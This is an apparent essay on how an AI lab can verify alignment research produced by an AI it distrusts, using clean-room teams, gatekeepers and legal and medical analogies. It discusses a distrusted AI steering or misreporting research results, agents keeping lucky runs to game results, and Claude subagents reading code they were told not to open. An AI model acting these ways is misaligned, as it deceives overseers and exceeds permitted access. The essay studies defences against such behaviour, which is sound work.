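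The laboratory decides to start with M because it has already used M to train a model. In the first draft of the brief, one of the readers asks for "a short extra round of training that gets deceptive answers below 5%".

The gatekeeper knows what M is and so can recognize a hint. She strikes out "short extra round of training", which narrows the search to methods like M, and "below 5%", which more or less gives away the AI's result. Then she shows the new version to an unexposed person who is not on the team and asks him to guess what answer the laboratory has in mind. If he guesses M, the brief needs more work. She logs every draft and the reason for each change. The version that goes out might read:

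> We want our language models to deceive users less. Find out what works best, and whether the improvement lasts as models get larger. Decide for yourselves what counts as deception and how to measure it. You have three sizes of the same model, none of them trained against deception, and enough computing time for about 200 training runs. Please use only the approved AI tools, and only research published before the date on the cover sheet. Before you train anything, register your tests, your scoring rules and the result you would count as a success. "Nothing we tried worked" is an acceptable answer. Send all questions to the gatekeeper and do not discuss the project with anyone else at the company. If you hear anything about earlier work on this problem, write down what you heard and when, and tell her the same day.

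The date on the cover sheet is the day before the AI began its research. Asking people to report what they hear limits the damage from a leak. If someone hears about M on day 40, the work the team deposited by day 39 still comes from unexposed people.

The clean team first registers its plan. It counts a model as deceptive when the model leaves the user believing something it has good reason to think false, whether by stating a falsehood or by dodging the question. It will call a method successful if the method closes at least a third of the gap between the untrained model and perfect honesty. Registering these choices first stops the team from changing the test later to suit a disappointing result.

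The team then finds that the untrained model deceives users in 30% of the test conversations, with false statements in 22% and evasions in 8%. Its best method lowers the total to 18%, which closes 40% of the gap. The team deposits its results, code and notes with the gatekeeper, who seals them.

The gatekeeper releases the second brief only now, asking the team to try training the model on examples of models admitting their mistakes. This method is M, but the brief omits where the idea came from and how well it is supposed to work. The team registers another plan and runs M through its own test. False statements fall from 22% to 6%, but evasions rise from 8% to 18%, so the total falls only from 30% to 24% and M closes just a fifth of the gap. The gatekeeper seals this result too and releases the full description, with the AI's own test and scoring rule. When the team rebuilds M from that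 description, deceptive answers fall from 20% to 5%.

Once all three results are sealed, the gatekeeper opens them and compares them with the AI's. Everyone has to agree on the rules for this comparison beforehand, and Raff's are a reasonable start. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper claimed a speedup of 700 times, he accepted 300 as the same order of magnitude. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. The AI reported a fall of 16 points and the team got 15, so M passes by the 10% standard.

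The AI had not made up its result. But M does much less on a test that counts evasions, because it mostly teaches the model to dodge questions it used to lie about. If the laboratory had given researchers only the full description, it would have concluded that M was fine. Giving them only the question would have produced a better method, but the laboratory wouldn't have known what was wrong with the model it had already trained.

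The exposed researchers may object that dodging a question isn't lying, and they would have a point, since a model that won't answer is often less dangerous than one that answers falsely. The dispute goes to two or three judges who worked on neither version. They get both definitions of deception and a sample of conversations, but aren't told which definition came from the AI. They then decide which definition the safety argument needs. If they decide that an evasion counts as deception when it leaves the user with a false belief, the laboratory takes the 4% figure out of the safety argument and tests its current model for evasions.

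A real case would be messier, because the two tests might differ in many ways and it might be impossible to tell which difference mattered.

### Who chooses the question?

The sample brief doesn't mention M, but it still identifies deception as the problem. That may be right, but the laboratory might be worried about deception because the distrusted AI surveyed the field and ranked it first. In that case, the clean team would spend months on a topic the AI chose. Rewording the brief won't fix this, because any brief has to specify what to study.

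Unexposed people could also choose the question. The laboratory could tell them what the model is for and ask what they would want to know before releasing it. They might name deception, or they might be more worried that the model behaves well only when a situation looks like a test.

If they choose something else, though, the laboratory learns nothing about M, which is still in its model. Two teams that answered different questions can't confirm or contradict each other, so the laboratory can't carry out most of the protocol's later steps. Choosing questions also takes time from unexposed people, who will be scarce. Newcomers who don't know the model well may choose worse questions than the AI did. They would also bring their own assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues list the biases that human researchers share among the reasons safety evidence can mislead.

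A compromise would be to have unexposed people write down their questions before they see any brief. The gatekeeper would then compare these questions with the readers' list of conclusions that depend on the AI. Where the two lists overlap, the clean team gets the question in the outsiders' words. M would probably be included this way, because most outsiders would think to ask "does it mislead people?" For conclusions that appear only on the readers' list, an exposed person still has to write the brief, and the laboratory should record that weakness next to the result.

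The outsiders will also have questions that aren't on the readers' list. Some will be naive, and human researchers may already have answered others. The rest will be questions that neither the AI nor anyone using it looked into, and an audit of the AI's work is likely to miss such gaps. Writing a list of the outsiders' questions might take a few days, so it could be worth doing even at a laboratory that never re-derives anything.

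## The case for checking the work instead of replacing the workers

Whether Method M makes models less deceptive doesn't depend on whether the distrusted AI lied about some other project, so a laboratory that wants to know about M should test M. The people who have worked with it for months are best placed to do that, because they know what it trains a model to do and can guess where it might fail. Replacing them wastes scarce skill to guard against an influence that a good test would expose anyway. A clean team that gets only the research question may never try M at all.

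The argument for checking the work directly challenges the strict argument for using only unexposed researchers. It looks right for a good deal of safety research, but it gets weaker as conclusions get harder to test.

### When the source of a claim matters

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. A valid proof in a convicted fraudster's notebook still proves the theorem. Rejecting M just because a dishonest AI thought of it would be the same mistake.

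But a claim's origin often does matter. If the only reason to believe that M cuts deceptive answers to 4% is that the AI reported it, we are relying on the AI as a witness, and it is reasonable to discount a witness who has lied before. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to the evidence against NEC.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five proposed methods for reducing deception works, so the odds that M works start at 1 to 4. If a trustworthy AI reports success for 90% of the methods that work and 5% of those that don't, its report that M works multiplies the odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%), to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. If an AI reports success 90% of the time whether or not a method works, its report is no evidence about M, and the probability stays at 20%.

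So M is now about as likely to work as any other untested method. If the laboratory's own staff then run a new test that is as accurate as a trustworthy AI's report, the probability that M works returns to 82%. It no longer matters that a dishonest AI invented M, or that the people running the test have read its reports, as long as neither fact made the test less accurate.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates these two ways of judging research in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Someone can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by studying the book or by looking into who wrote it and how. Most people do both, and rely more on the second when the book is hard to judge. Carlsmith notes that researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to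 do good work, but that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. A laboratory that distrusts its AI has evidence of the opposite, so it has to rely entirely on inspecting the work.

### What a check can settle

How well that goes depends on what the AI produced.

| What the AI produced | How to check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-checked proof | Run the proof checker again | Whether the theorem says anything useful about real models |
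| Code and its results | Re-run the code, then vary the settings, data and scoring | Faults that nobody thinks to vary |
| An empirical claim | Collect new data with a new test | Whether the new test measures the right thing |
| A judgment about what a result means for safety | Argue about it | Most of the question |

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions and decide whether the result is useful. For example, an AI could prove that a monitor catches every deceptive answer after defining a deceptive answer as one that contradicts an entry in a database. The proof would be valid, but the monitor would miss evasive answers that don't contradict any entry. Reading the theorem and definitions is usually much less work than finding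 a new proof, and researchers who have seen the AI's work can do it, preferably alongside someone who hasn't grown used to the AI's definitions. But formal proofs cover only a small part of safety research. Carlsmith regards formal methods as less central to alignment research than experiments.

Reviewers can re-run M's code to check whether the 4% figure is real, then change one thing at a time. Using new random seeds shows whether the AI kept a lucky run, as some agents in Anthropic's August study tried to do, and scoring the answers with a different program shows whether the gain depends on how the AI counted them.

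New data can test the claim. In the worked example, the clean team found that M had a much smaller effect when the test counted evasions. Exposed researchers could have found that in a few days if they had thought of evasions. They might have thought of them, because they had read M's training examples and could wonder what else the model learned from them. Or they might have spent so long with the AI's definition of deception that it seemed like the only one. A laboratory could reduce that risk by asking a few unexposed people to write the test and letting the exposed experts run it. Unexposed people would have far less work to do than if they had to derive a replacement for M.

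Some new data would be very expensive to produce. Checking a finding about pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, could mean training several models from scratch. Carlsmith warns that such experiments could quickly require a lot of computing power.

Judgments about safety are the hardest to check. Carlsmith calls research "empirical" when people can evaluate it with experiments and further predictions, as they do in biology or physics, and "conceptual" when they can only think and argue about it. His examples of conceptual work include identifying threats, designing overall strategies, and making safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He is fairly optimistic that people can judge empirical alignment research because scientists have a good record with similar work. He thinks people's record is much weaker in philosophy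 and futurism, where disagreements last and no experiment can settle them.

What counts as conceptual work can change with time. Researchers could once only argue about whether models might behave well in training to hide other aims, but they can now run some experiments on the question. Carlsmith therefore counts work as conceptual if nobody can test it before they need the answer. This definition suits a laboratory that distrusts its AI and may have to decide within weeks whether to keep using its current model.

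Even when an AI does only empirical work, someone has to combine the results into a judgment about risk, a step Carlsmith considers at least partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues find that the empirical work itself also requires judgment. In red teaming, where researchers try to provoke a model into behaving badly, someone has to choose which behaviors to look for, build the situation, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. Each choice might look like a technical detail to someone checking the code.

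Carlsmith hopes that AI systems doing empirical research will eventually help people evaluate conceptual research, for instance by testing ways to supervise an AI on questions its supervisors can't answer. A laboratory that stops trusting its AI loses that help, at least until it has another AI it trusts.

### The chardet dispute: clean process or clean result?

A 2026 dispute over a software library was about whether measuring the finished work can make up for a lack of separation between the old work and the new. The library, chardet, guesses a text's character encoding so that Python programs can read it correctly. It has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and released it under the LGPL, a license that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Pilgrim withdrew from the internet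 in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over maintenance in 2012. The license kept chardet out of Python's standard library, which had frustrated Blanchard for a decade.

In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the much looser MIT license. He had written the requirements and Claude had written the code, all in five days. Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* that Pilgrim reappeared to object. Pilgrim wrote that the complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

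Blanchard conceded the exposure and agreed that this had not been a traditional clean room, but he called the method "a means to an end, not the end itself". The end was code that did not derive from the original, and he thought he could show that by measurement. He used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. The new version's similarity to the previous one was at most 1.3% and averaged 0.04%. JPlag found only three short matches between them, including routine import statements and the setup for a command-line tool. Most earlier releases had averaged more than 80% similarity to the release before.

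Claude had probably seen the old code as well. Willison thought it very likely that Claude's training data included chardet but saw no way to confirm it. Blanchard later asked Claude to describe the library from memory, without searching the web or running commands. Claude explained the design in detail, though it left out several components and got a formula wrong. He accepts that Claude was trained on the code.

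The separation did not hold during the work either. Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old code and started it in an empty repository. On the first day, one of its subagents (helpers that Claude assigns smaller tasks) tried to open the old code, and he blocked it. Two days later, subagents read a 567-line file from the old version in full without his asking. By then Claude had finished the part of the program that detects encodings. Blanchard had also deliberately shown it a few old files that were almost entirely his own work. He documented all this from the session transcripts, which he published. They show less separation than he had described in his first reply to Pilgrim, which said that he began with "no access to the old source tree".

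Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, explains why the 1.3% figure doesn't settle whether the new version derives from the old. If an AI had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the two versions would score as dissimilar, yet most people would agree that one derived from the other. Blanchard answers that the design changed too, from dozens of detectors running side by side to a sequence of 12 stages. He adds that the detectors now in Firefox and at Google, written without chardet's code, use the same basic techniques as his new version. NEC made a similar argument about its microcode.

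The lawyers who have commented mostly side with him on the license. Willison quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL and saw no basis for requiring the new chardet to keep the old license, since nobody had identified protected material from the old version that survived in the new one. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker thinks this is probably right, even though Blanchard's knowledge of the old library "could not be cleansed". No court has ruled on it. Bradley Kuhn is leading an analysis for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, and expects it to take a long time.

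For copyright, a clean result may well be enough. It is certainly enough for programmers who only want to identify encodings, because they can measure the new version's speed and accuracy without knowing who wrote it. A laboratory asking about M is mostly in the same position, because it wants to know whether M works and doesn't mind whether the idea is original.

Similarity checkers such as JPlag won't help where researchers can't measure whether a result is correct. A new safety report could share no sentence with the AI's and still use its definition of deception, much as a Lisp version of chardet would keep the original's design. A result of this kind is clean only if it is correct. When nobody can test that, a clean process at least rules out one source of error.

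A clean process also needs evidence that it was clean. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, describes ArtCraft, a set of programs for which a developer reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven of Adobe's creative applications. The project calls them clean-room reimplementations, but Guadamuz writes that it is unclear whether this claim stands up to scrutiny. Chardet's process was openly compromised, but Blanchard published the transcripts, so outsiders can see which files Claude read and when, and judge how much it mattered.

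### Taking out the distrusted author's work

Removing the AI's contributions and checking which conclusions still stand takes less work than re-deriving or retesting everything. Medical researchers have done this with the work of human authors. The best-known case is probably Joachim Boldt, a German anesthesiologist and a leading authority on hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors gave to seriously ill patients to keep up their blood volume. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* (Wiedermann, 2014) reports that journals retracted 88 of his papers in March 2011 because he had allegedly failed to get ethical approval for the research. Several papers also contained fabrications.

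Other researchers had already used Boldt's work. *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*, an earlier review by Zarychanski, included seven studies with Boldt as an author. The journal's editors warned readers to interpret the review with "extreme caution" until its authors published a new analysis.

In 2013 Zarychanski and his colleagues published a larger meta-analysis, a statistical combination of separate studies, in the medical journal *JAMA*. It covered 38 trials comparing the starch with other fluids, and 35 of these, with 10,880 patients, had data on deaths. Seven were Boldt's. Journals had never retracted them because, as MDedge reported, they were older than the misconduct investigation's cutoff date of 1999. The researchers calculated the risk of death with and without them, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Fluid replacement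 with hydroxyethyl starch increases risk of mortality* gives the results:

| Trials included | Risk of death relative to other fluids | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.07 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| All except Boldt's seven | 1.09 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Boldt's seven alone | 0.91 | 0.74 to 1.12 |

Excluding Boldt's trials barely changed the estimate, but it made the evidence that the starch was killing people much clearer. The confidence interval had reached down to 1.00, which would mean no difference in risk, and without his trials it lay entirely above 1. If 200 of every 1,000 patients would have died on other fluids, a relative risk of 1.09 means about 18 extra deaths.

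This supports the case for checking. Zarychanski had already built a review partly on Boldt's trials, so he was an exposed researcher by any definition. But he could delete Boldt's results from a spreadsheet without having to forget them, and nobody had to enroll another patient.

The method also works on a large scale. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, removed retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Most conclusions held, and those based on few studies were the most likely to change. Distorted conclusions from 68 reviews had appeared in 157 medical guideline documents. Researchers seldom make such corrections unprompted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026)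 reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Subtracting distrusted results would be harder for an AI laboratory than it was in Boldt's case. Boldt's name was on his trials, and dozens of trials by other people remained after his were removed. If only the distrusted AI ever tested M, removing its results leaves no evidence about M. The laboratory would still learn which conclusions need new work and which have enough support from elsewhere. But a list of the AI's own papers would miss the two human-invented methods that the laboratory judged with the AI's test, and the laboratory would keep those methods based on a bad test.

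The remaining evidence may also be flawed. Wiedermann found selective reporting in three later studies of the starch that had nothing to do with Boldt. One reported that 8 patients had needed dialysis or similar treatment, when the figure for everyone in the study was 82. And if the AI steered everyone away from an important experiment, deleting its papers still leaves that experiment undone.

### Errors that get past reviewers

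The case so far depends on exposed experts being able to find errors when they look for them. Both human and AI auditors have missed many of the flaws that researchers planted in machine-learning research code. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect that errors in AI-made alignment research will be harder for people to catch than errors in human work.

One, already mentioned, is that training on human approval doesn't remove the mistakes reviewers miss. This changes the earlier calculation about M, where passing a new test was strong evidence because only 5% of methods that don't work would pass. That figure may be about right for a method chosen at random, but the AI could have tried 150 methods and kept the one that looked best to people who think about tests in much the same way as the laboratory's staff. Suppose a method selected like this passes 60% of the time even when it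 doesn't work. Passing then multiplies the odds that M works by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 20% to about 27% instead of 82%. In this case, where M came from still matters after the test, and it isn't a fallacy to take that into account.

AI systems also make mistakes that people would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model taking the test see that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that and so might not think to check for it. Mistakes like this may be easy to fix once somebody notices them.

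Agents with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data are likely to share errors, so agreement among fifty of them could be little stronger evidence than one agent's opinion. People share biases too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI work to be correlated in additional ways that are hard to identify.

Finally, a solution for systems far more capable than people might rest on arguments that people can't follow, so reviewers couldn't find errors in them. Re-derivation wouldn't check those arguments either, because a human clean team would have to find a different argument or report that it had failed.

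Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not be able to rely on science to correct itself, because a laboratory that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake. Physicists in the nineteenth century could be wrong for decades without serious harm. They widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 changed their minds.

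These are good reasons for people to redo important work instead of only reading it, especially when the conclusion is a judgment that no experiment can test in time. But they apply whether or not those people have seen the AI's work, so the choice between exposed and unexposed researchers still depends on how much of the AI's thinking the exposed ones would unknowingly repeat when starting over.

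## The case that no team can be kept unexposed

The choice between exposed and unexposed researchers matters only if a laboratory can find unexposed ones and keep them unexposed. A skeptic would say it can't, because researchers read the same papers, run the same tests and talk to each other at conferences, so a finding important enough to redo has probably reached most of the people competent to redo it.

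The skeptic would add that a failed clean room is worse than none. If exposed researchers confirm that method M makes models less deceptive, everyone knows to discount their result a little. But if a supposedly clean team reports the same result after one member picked up the AI's definition of deception from a talk, the laboratory will count the AI's idea as independent support for M, and may release a model because of it.

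American courts have faced a similar problem for more than fifty years, since they sometimes have to decide whether a prosecution team has kept clear of information it may not use.

### The Kastigar rule

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. The government can compel them to testify by granting immunity. Under a 1970 law, this can be "use immunity", which means prosecutors can still charge the witness but can't use the testimony or anything derived from it against them.

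In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses who had refused to answer a California grand jury's questions argued that immunity from the use of their testimony protected them too little. They said prosecutors might get leads or names from the testimony, and nobody could later identify all the subtle ways it had helped. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Supreme Court, answered that the prosecution bears the burden of proof and cannot meet it just by denying that it used the testimony. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Derivative Use Immunity* quotes the requirement that evidence come from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

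A clean team could adopt the same rule. Its members can often show where an idea came from, even though they can't prove that they never heard of M. If their test for deception comes from a 2019 paper, or from a notebook entry that predates the AI's research, the laboratory can check that source.

### Iran-Contra: shielding people from a television broadcast

In 1985 and 1986, officials in Ronald Reagan's White House secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages, and diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, a rebel army in Nicaragua. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, ran much of the operation. His superior was the national security adviser, Admiral John Poindexter.

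Congress wanted the facts quickly and gave both men use immunity. They testified at public hearings in July 1987. Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel investigating the affair, had warned Congress in January that immunity could make it very hard to prosecute them. He prosecuted them anyway, so his staff had to avoid testimony that much of the country was watching on television.

Judge Gerhard Gesell (1988), in *United States v. Poindexter*, described how the prosecutors tried to avoid exposure to immunized testimony. Employees with no part in the prosecution, whom the office called "tainted", first read the newspapers and hearing transcripts and cut out the references to that testimony. Prosecutors read only what remained, and switched off any broadcast that came near the subject. Anyone who saw or heard something by accident reported it to a lawyer named Douglass, who had no other role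 in the prosecution once the immunized testimony began. He dealt with about 75 reports in nine months. Most concerned a headline or a few words of a broadcast, and Gesell thought only two or three were significant. In a few cases the employee moved to unrelated work.

The grand jurors, who had to decide whether to bring charges, also agreed to avoid the news. Prosecutors told witnesses to leave out anything they had first learned from the immunized testimony, and asked them narrow questions to keep them from straying into it. Before jurors asked their own questions, the prosecutors usually sent the witness out of the room and checked the wording.

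According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, Walsh's office also wrote down the statements of likely witnesses before the hearings, a practice its lawyers called "canning." It sealed the documents, interviews and leads it had gathered before the first immunity order on April 10, 1987. The sealed files later helped persuade Gesell that Walsh had known of every important witness before Congress immunized anyone.

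Even the judges who later ruled against Walsh accepted that the prosecutors had been kept from North's testimony. But many of the witnesses were officials who had worked with North, and they had watched his testimony, read about it or answered questions about it. Gesell conceded that it had probably refreshed the memories of a considerable number of them, and that nobody could tell what they would have remembered otherwise. He was not troubled by this as long as they told the truth.

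A jury convicted North in 1989, but the federal appeals court in Washington set the convictions aside the following year. On rehearing, the majority explained again in *United States v. North* (1990) that a witness who draws on a defendant's compelled testimony harms him as much as a prosecutor who does. If only prosecutors had to avoid the testimony, a witness's lawyer could study it and use it to prepare the witness for trial. The judges also noted that at least one crucial witness had changed his account to Congress after hearing North testify.

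The judges ordered the trial court to go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecution had to show that none of it drew on North's testimony. At first the judges seemed to accept only proof that the witness had never been exposed to the testimony or that Walsh's office had recorded everything the witness said before the exposure. On rehearing they said that other methods might work, but that proof would be extremely difficult without an earlier record. Walsh then dropped the case.

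In *United States v. Oliver L. North*, Chief Judge Patricia Wald objected that the majority had made such prosecutions practically impossible. Lawyers can't record every line of testimony in advance, she wrote, because one witness's answers often suggest new questions for an earlier witness. She would have required the defense to produce a specific sign of contamination before the court held a full hearing. In an earlier dissent, she had noted that North's lawyers could not identify a single tainted statement.

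The same problem arose in Poindexter's trial. Every witness had been exposed to his testimony to Congress, so Judge Harold Greene compared what each was expected to say with that testimony and with any earlier statements by the witness. He then questioned the witnesses he had doubts about at a hearing. One was North, who had watched the testimony on television and spent days studying it for his own defense. North said he couldn't separate what he remembered from what he had studied. Greene decided North was lying to help his old boss, and allowed prosecutors to call him as a witness.

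The appeals court reversed all five of Poindexter's convictions. In *United States v. Poindexter* (1991), Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote that even if North's claim deserved no weight, the prosecution still had to show that Poindexter's testimony hadn't influenced North, and it had not done so. Chief Judge Abner Mikva, dissenting in part, complained that future defendants would need only "a well timed case of amnesia".

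An AI laboratory doesn't have to be this strict. The court was protecting North's and Poindexter's constitutional rights, so it excluded even accurate memories if the testimony had refreshed them. A distrusted AI has no comparable right to keep its ideas from being used. The laboratory would welcome a correct result whatever had prompted it, but it worries that a leak will make a wrong answer look right.

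In two other ways, though, the laboratory's position is worse than Walsh's. Walsh could separate the prosecutors, who ran the case, from the witnesses, who supplied the evidence. Members of a clean team do both jobs, since they choose the tests and judge what the results mean. Walsh also knew months ahead that the testimony was coming, because Congress had warned him and delayed it. A laboratory learns that its AI is untrustworthy only after its staff have been reading the AI's work for months or years, when it is too late to record what they thought before they read it.

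The counterpart to Mikva's complaint is that if a laboratory throws out a clean team's work after any leak, one person can make the project fail by mentioning M to a team member. That person might be a researcher who wants the project to fail because their reputation depends on M, or might mention M by mistake.

### Guantánamo: new interviewers, same prisoners

The interviewers at Guantánamo had taken no part in the earlier interrogations, but that did not help. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and tortured some of them for information. In 2006, the government moved Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri and 13 others to its naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Prosecutors believed that courts would reject what the men had told the CIA, so in early 2007 agents from the FBI and military investigative services questioned them again. People called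 these interviewers "clean teams", which here means only that they were new to the prisoners.

Al-Nashiri is accused of planning the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which killed 17 American sailors. Han (2023), in *The 2007 GTMO ‘Clean Team’ Interviews Fail in U.S. v. Nashiri*, reports that none of the three agents had met him before. They shared tea and pastries with him. They said that they were independent of the people who had held him before and that they weren't interested in what he had said then. He described his part in the bombing in detail.

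In August 2023, the military judge Lanny Acosta excluded those statements. A psychologist who helped run the CIA program described its relationship with prisoners as a "contract" under which the worst treatment would not return if they kept answering questions. Acosta found that al-Nashiri had brought this expectation to Guantánamo, and that the agents had not done enough to undo it. Al-Nashiri was still at a site where the CIA had abused him, and nobody told him that prosecutors couldn't use his earlier confessions, so the new agents benefited from the torture whether or not they knew about it.

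Poor records also weakened the government's case. Al-Nashiri stopped the interview on the third day, so he evidently understood by then that he could. Prosecutors argued that the whole interview had therefore been voluntary. But nobody had recorded it, and the agents' memo did not give the time of each admission, so Acosta couldn't tell whether any of them came after al-Nashiri realized he was free to refuse. The appeals court for military commissions unanimously upheld the ruling in *United States v. Al-Nashiri* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Richardson.

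Judges have since done the same in the case against the men accused of planning the September 11 attacks. In April 2025, Colonel Matthew McCall excluded what Ammar al Baluchi had told the FBI. According to Lawdragon (2025), a legal news site, the CIA had questioned al Baluchi more than 1,110 times at five secret prisons.

In August 2026 McCall's successor, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Schrama, excluded the statements of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the alleged mastermind. FBI agents had interviewed Mohammed four months after he arrived, in a part of the base that the CIA had used as a secret prison. Lawdragon quotes Schrama's finding that the sessions "did not represent a genuine break from his past treatment". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Schrama also found that the agents had intentionally not told Mohammed of his right to stay silent and consult a lawyer.

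Schrama excluded the statements of the remaining two defendants in October. Lawdragon's *Sept. 11 Judge Suppresses Final FBI Confession* (2026) gives the state of the appeals:

| Defendant | Statements excluded | Appeal, as of October 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri | August 2023 | Government lost |
| Ammar al Baluchi | April 2025 | Argued in February 2026, no decision yet |
| Khalid Sheikh Mohammed | August 2026 | Prosecutors chose not to appeal |
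| Mustafa al Hawsawi | October 2026 | Prosecutors chose not to appeal |
| Walid bin Attash | October 2026 | Prosecutors had not decided |

When someone confesses again after a coerced confession, judges look at how much time has passed and whether the place and the questioners have changed. The government had replaced the questioners but had not changed the place enough, and Schrama noted that the agents questioned bin Attash about subjects the CIA had already forced him to discuss.

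These rulings are about whether the statements were voluntary, not whether they were true, which is what a laboratory would want to know about a research result. The comparison is useful for a narrower point, that replacing the investigators does not help if the source they question is still affected by what came before.

A clean team learns from the models it studies and from its data and tests. Suppose the laboratory gives the team a model already trained with M and asks how often the model deceives people. In the worked example, M made models dodge questions they had previously lied about. The team would see few lies and might conclude that lying is a minor problem, even if no member had heard of M.

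The sample brief avoided this by supplying models that nobody had trained against deception. That may not be possible if the distrusted AI helped produce training data for every recent model in the company. The laboratory would then have to use an older model and accept that its behavior might differ from the current model's.

### How M could reach a clean team

Walsh's staff had to avoid only one set of hearings, and they knew the dates. Research ideas spread in more ways, most of which are harder to notice than a headline.

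| Route | How it could carry M | What the laboratory can do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | A member once read a survey that recommends M | Bar papers written after the AI began its work | Whatever members had already read |
| Shared tests and code | A public testing package includes the AI's scoring rule | Trace who wrote each part, or use an older version | AI contributions published under a person's name |
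| Colleagues | Someone says at lunch that deception is "basically solved" | Keep the team apart and log what it hears | Conversations outside work |
| Reviewers | A reviewer asks why the plan omits training on admitted mistakes | Vet reviewers and send comments through the gatekeeper | A shortage of unexposed reviewers |
| Choice of problem | The field studies deception because the AI ranked it first | Ask outsiders for their own questions | Outsiders who follow the same field |
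| AI tools | An assistant that learned about M suggests it | Use a model trained before the AI's work appeared | Weaker help from an older model |

Banning recent papers, as the sample brief does with its cover-sheet date, limits only what the team reads during the project. Members may have read about M the year before, when they had no reason to avoid it.

A leak can affect a team's work even if it doesn't include the method. A team that hears deception is "basically solved", and believes it, will search longer for a solution and may be readier to accept a good score.

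Reviewers are an easily overlooked source of exposure because they join late. Suppose a clean team plans to count evasions as deception, and a reviewer who knows the field asks it to use the standard test instead so that people can compare the results. That is normally good advice, but if the distrusted AI wrote the standard test, following the advice brings the AI's definition of deception back into the work, and the team might never learn where that definition came from.

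Asking an AI assistant what it knows about M could rule the assistant out if it gave a full answer, but a blank answer wouldn't clear it, because a model can pick up a habit from thousands of papers without being able to name one. Claude, for example, had trained on chardet's code but had only a partial memory of it. The safest choice is an assistant whose training data ends before the distrusted AI started work, but the longer that AI worked, the more outdated the assistant will be.

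The more papers someone has read on a topic, the more likely they are to have seen one that builds on the AI's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of papers on deception do. A specialist who has read 200 deception papers chosen at random has an 87% chance of having seen at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and someone from a neighboring field who has read 20 has an 18% chance.

A team of five specialists who chose their reading independently would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of all being unexposed. Five people from the neighboring field would have a 37% chance. Specialists read many of the same papers, so their real odds are better, but even if all five had read the same 200 papers, the chance would be only 13%. The strict rule for exposure therefore tends to exclude the people who know the subject best.

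The result depends heavily on the 1%. If the laboratory never published anything about M, that figure could be close to zero for outside researchers, and the skeptic's argument would mostly fail. Publishing an AI's findings lets other people check them, but it also leaves fewer people who could later work on the question without having seen them.

### How much AI has changed the literature

Several large studies have measured AI's effect on scientific papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves". The researchers used earlier years to predict how often each word would otherwise appear. If a word was predicted to appear in 1% of abstracts but appeared in 5%, language models probably helped write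 at least 4% of them. Combining many such words, the researchers estimated that scientists had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts published in 2024.

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to about 1.1 million papers. They estimated that by September 2024 language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers, the highest share of any field they studied. Both estimates are probably well below today's level.

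Neither study measures where ideas came from. An author who asked a model to fix the grammar is counted the same as one who took the hypothesis from it. The methods also can't identify which model an author used, so the numbers would look the same whether or not the distrusted AI was one of the models used.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, bears more directly on which problems scientists choose. It covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics across the whole field and 22% less engagement between scientists.

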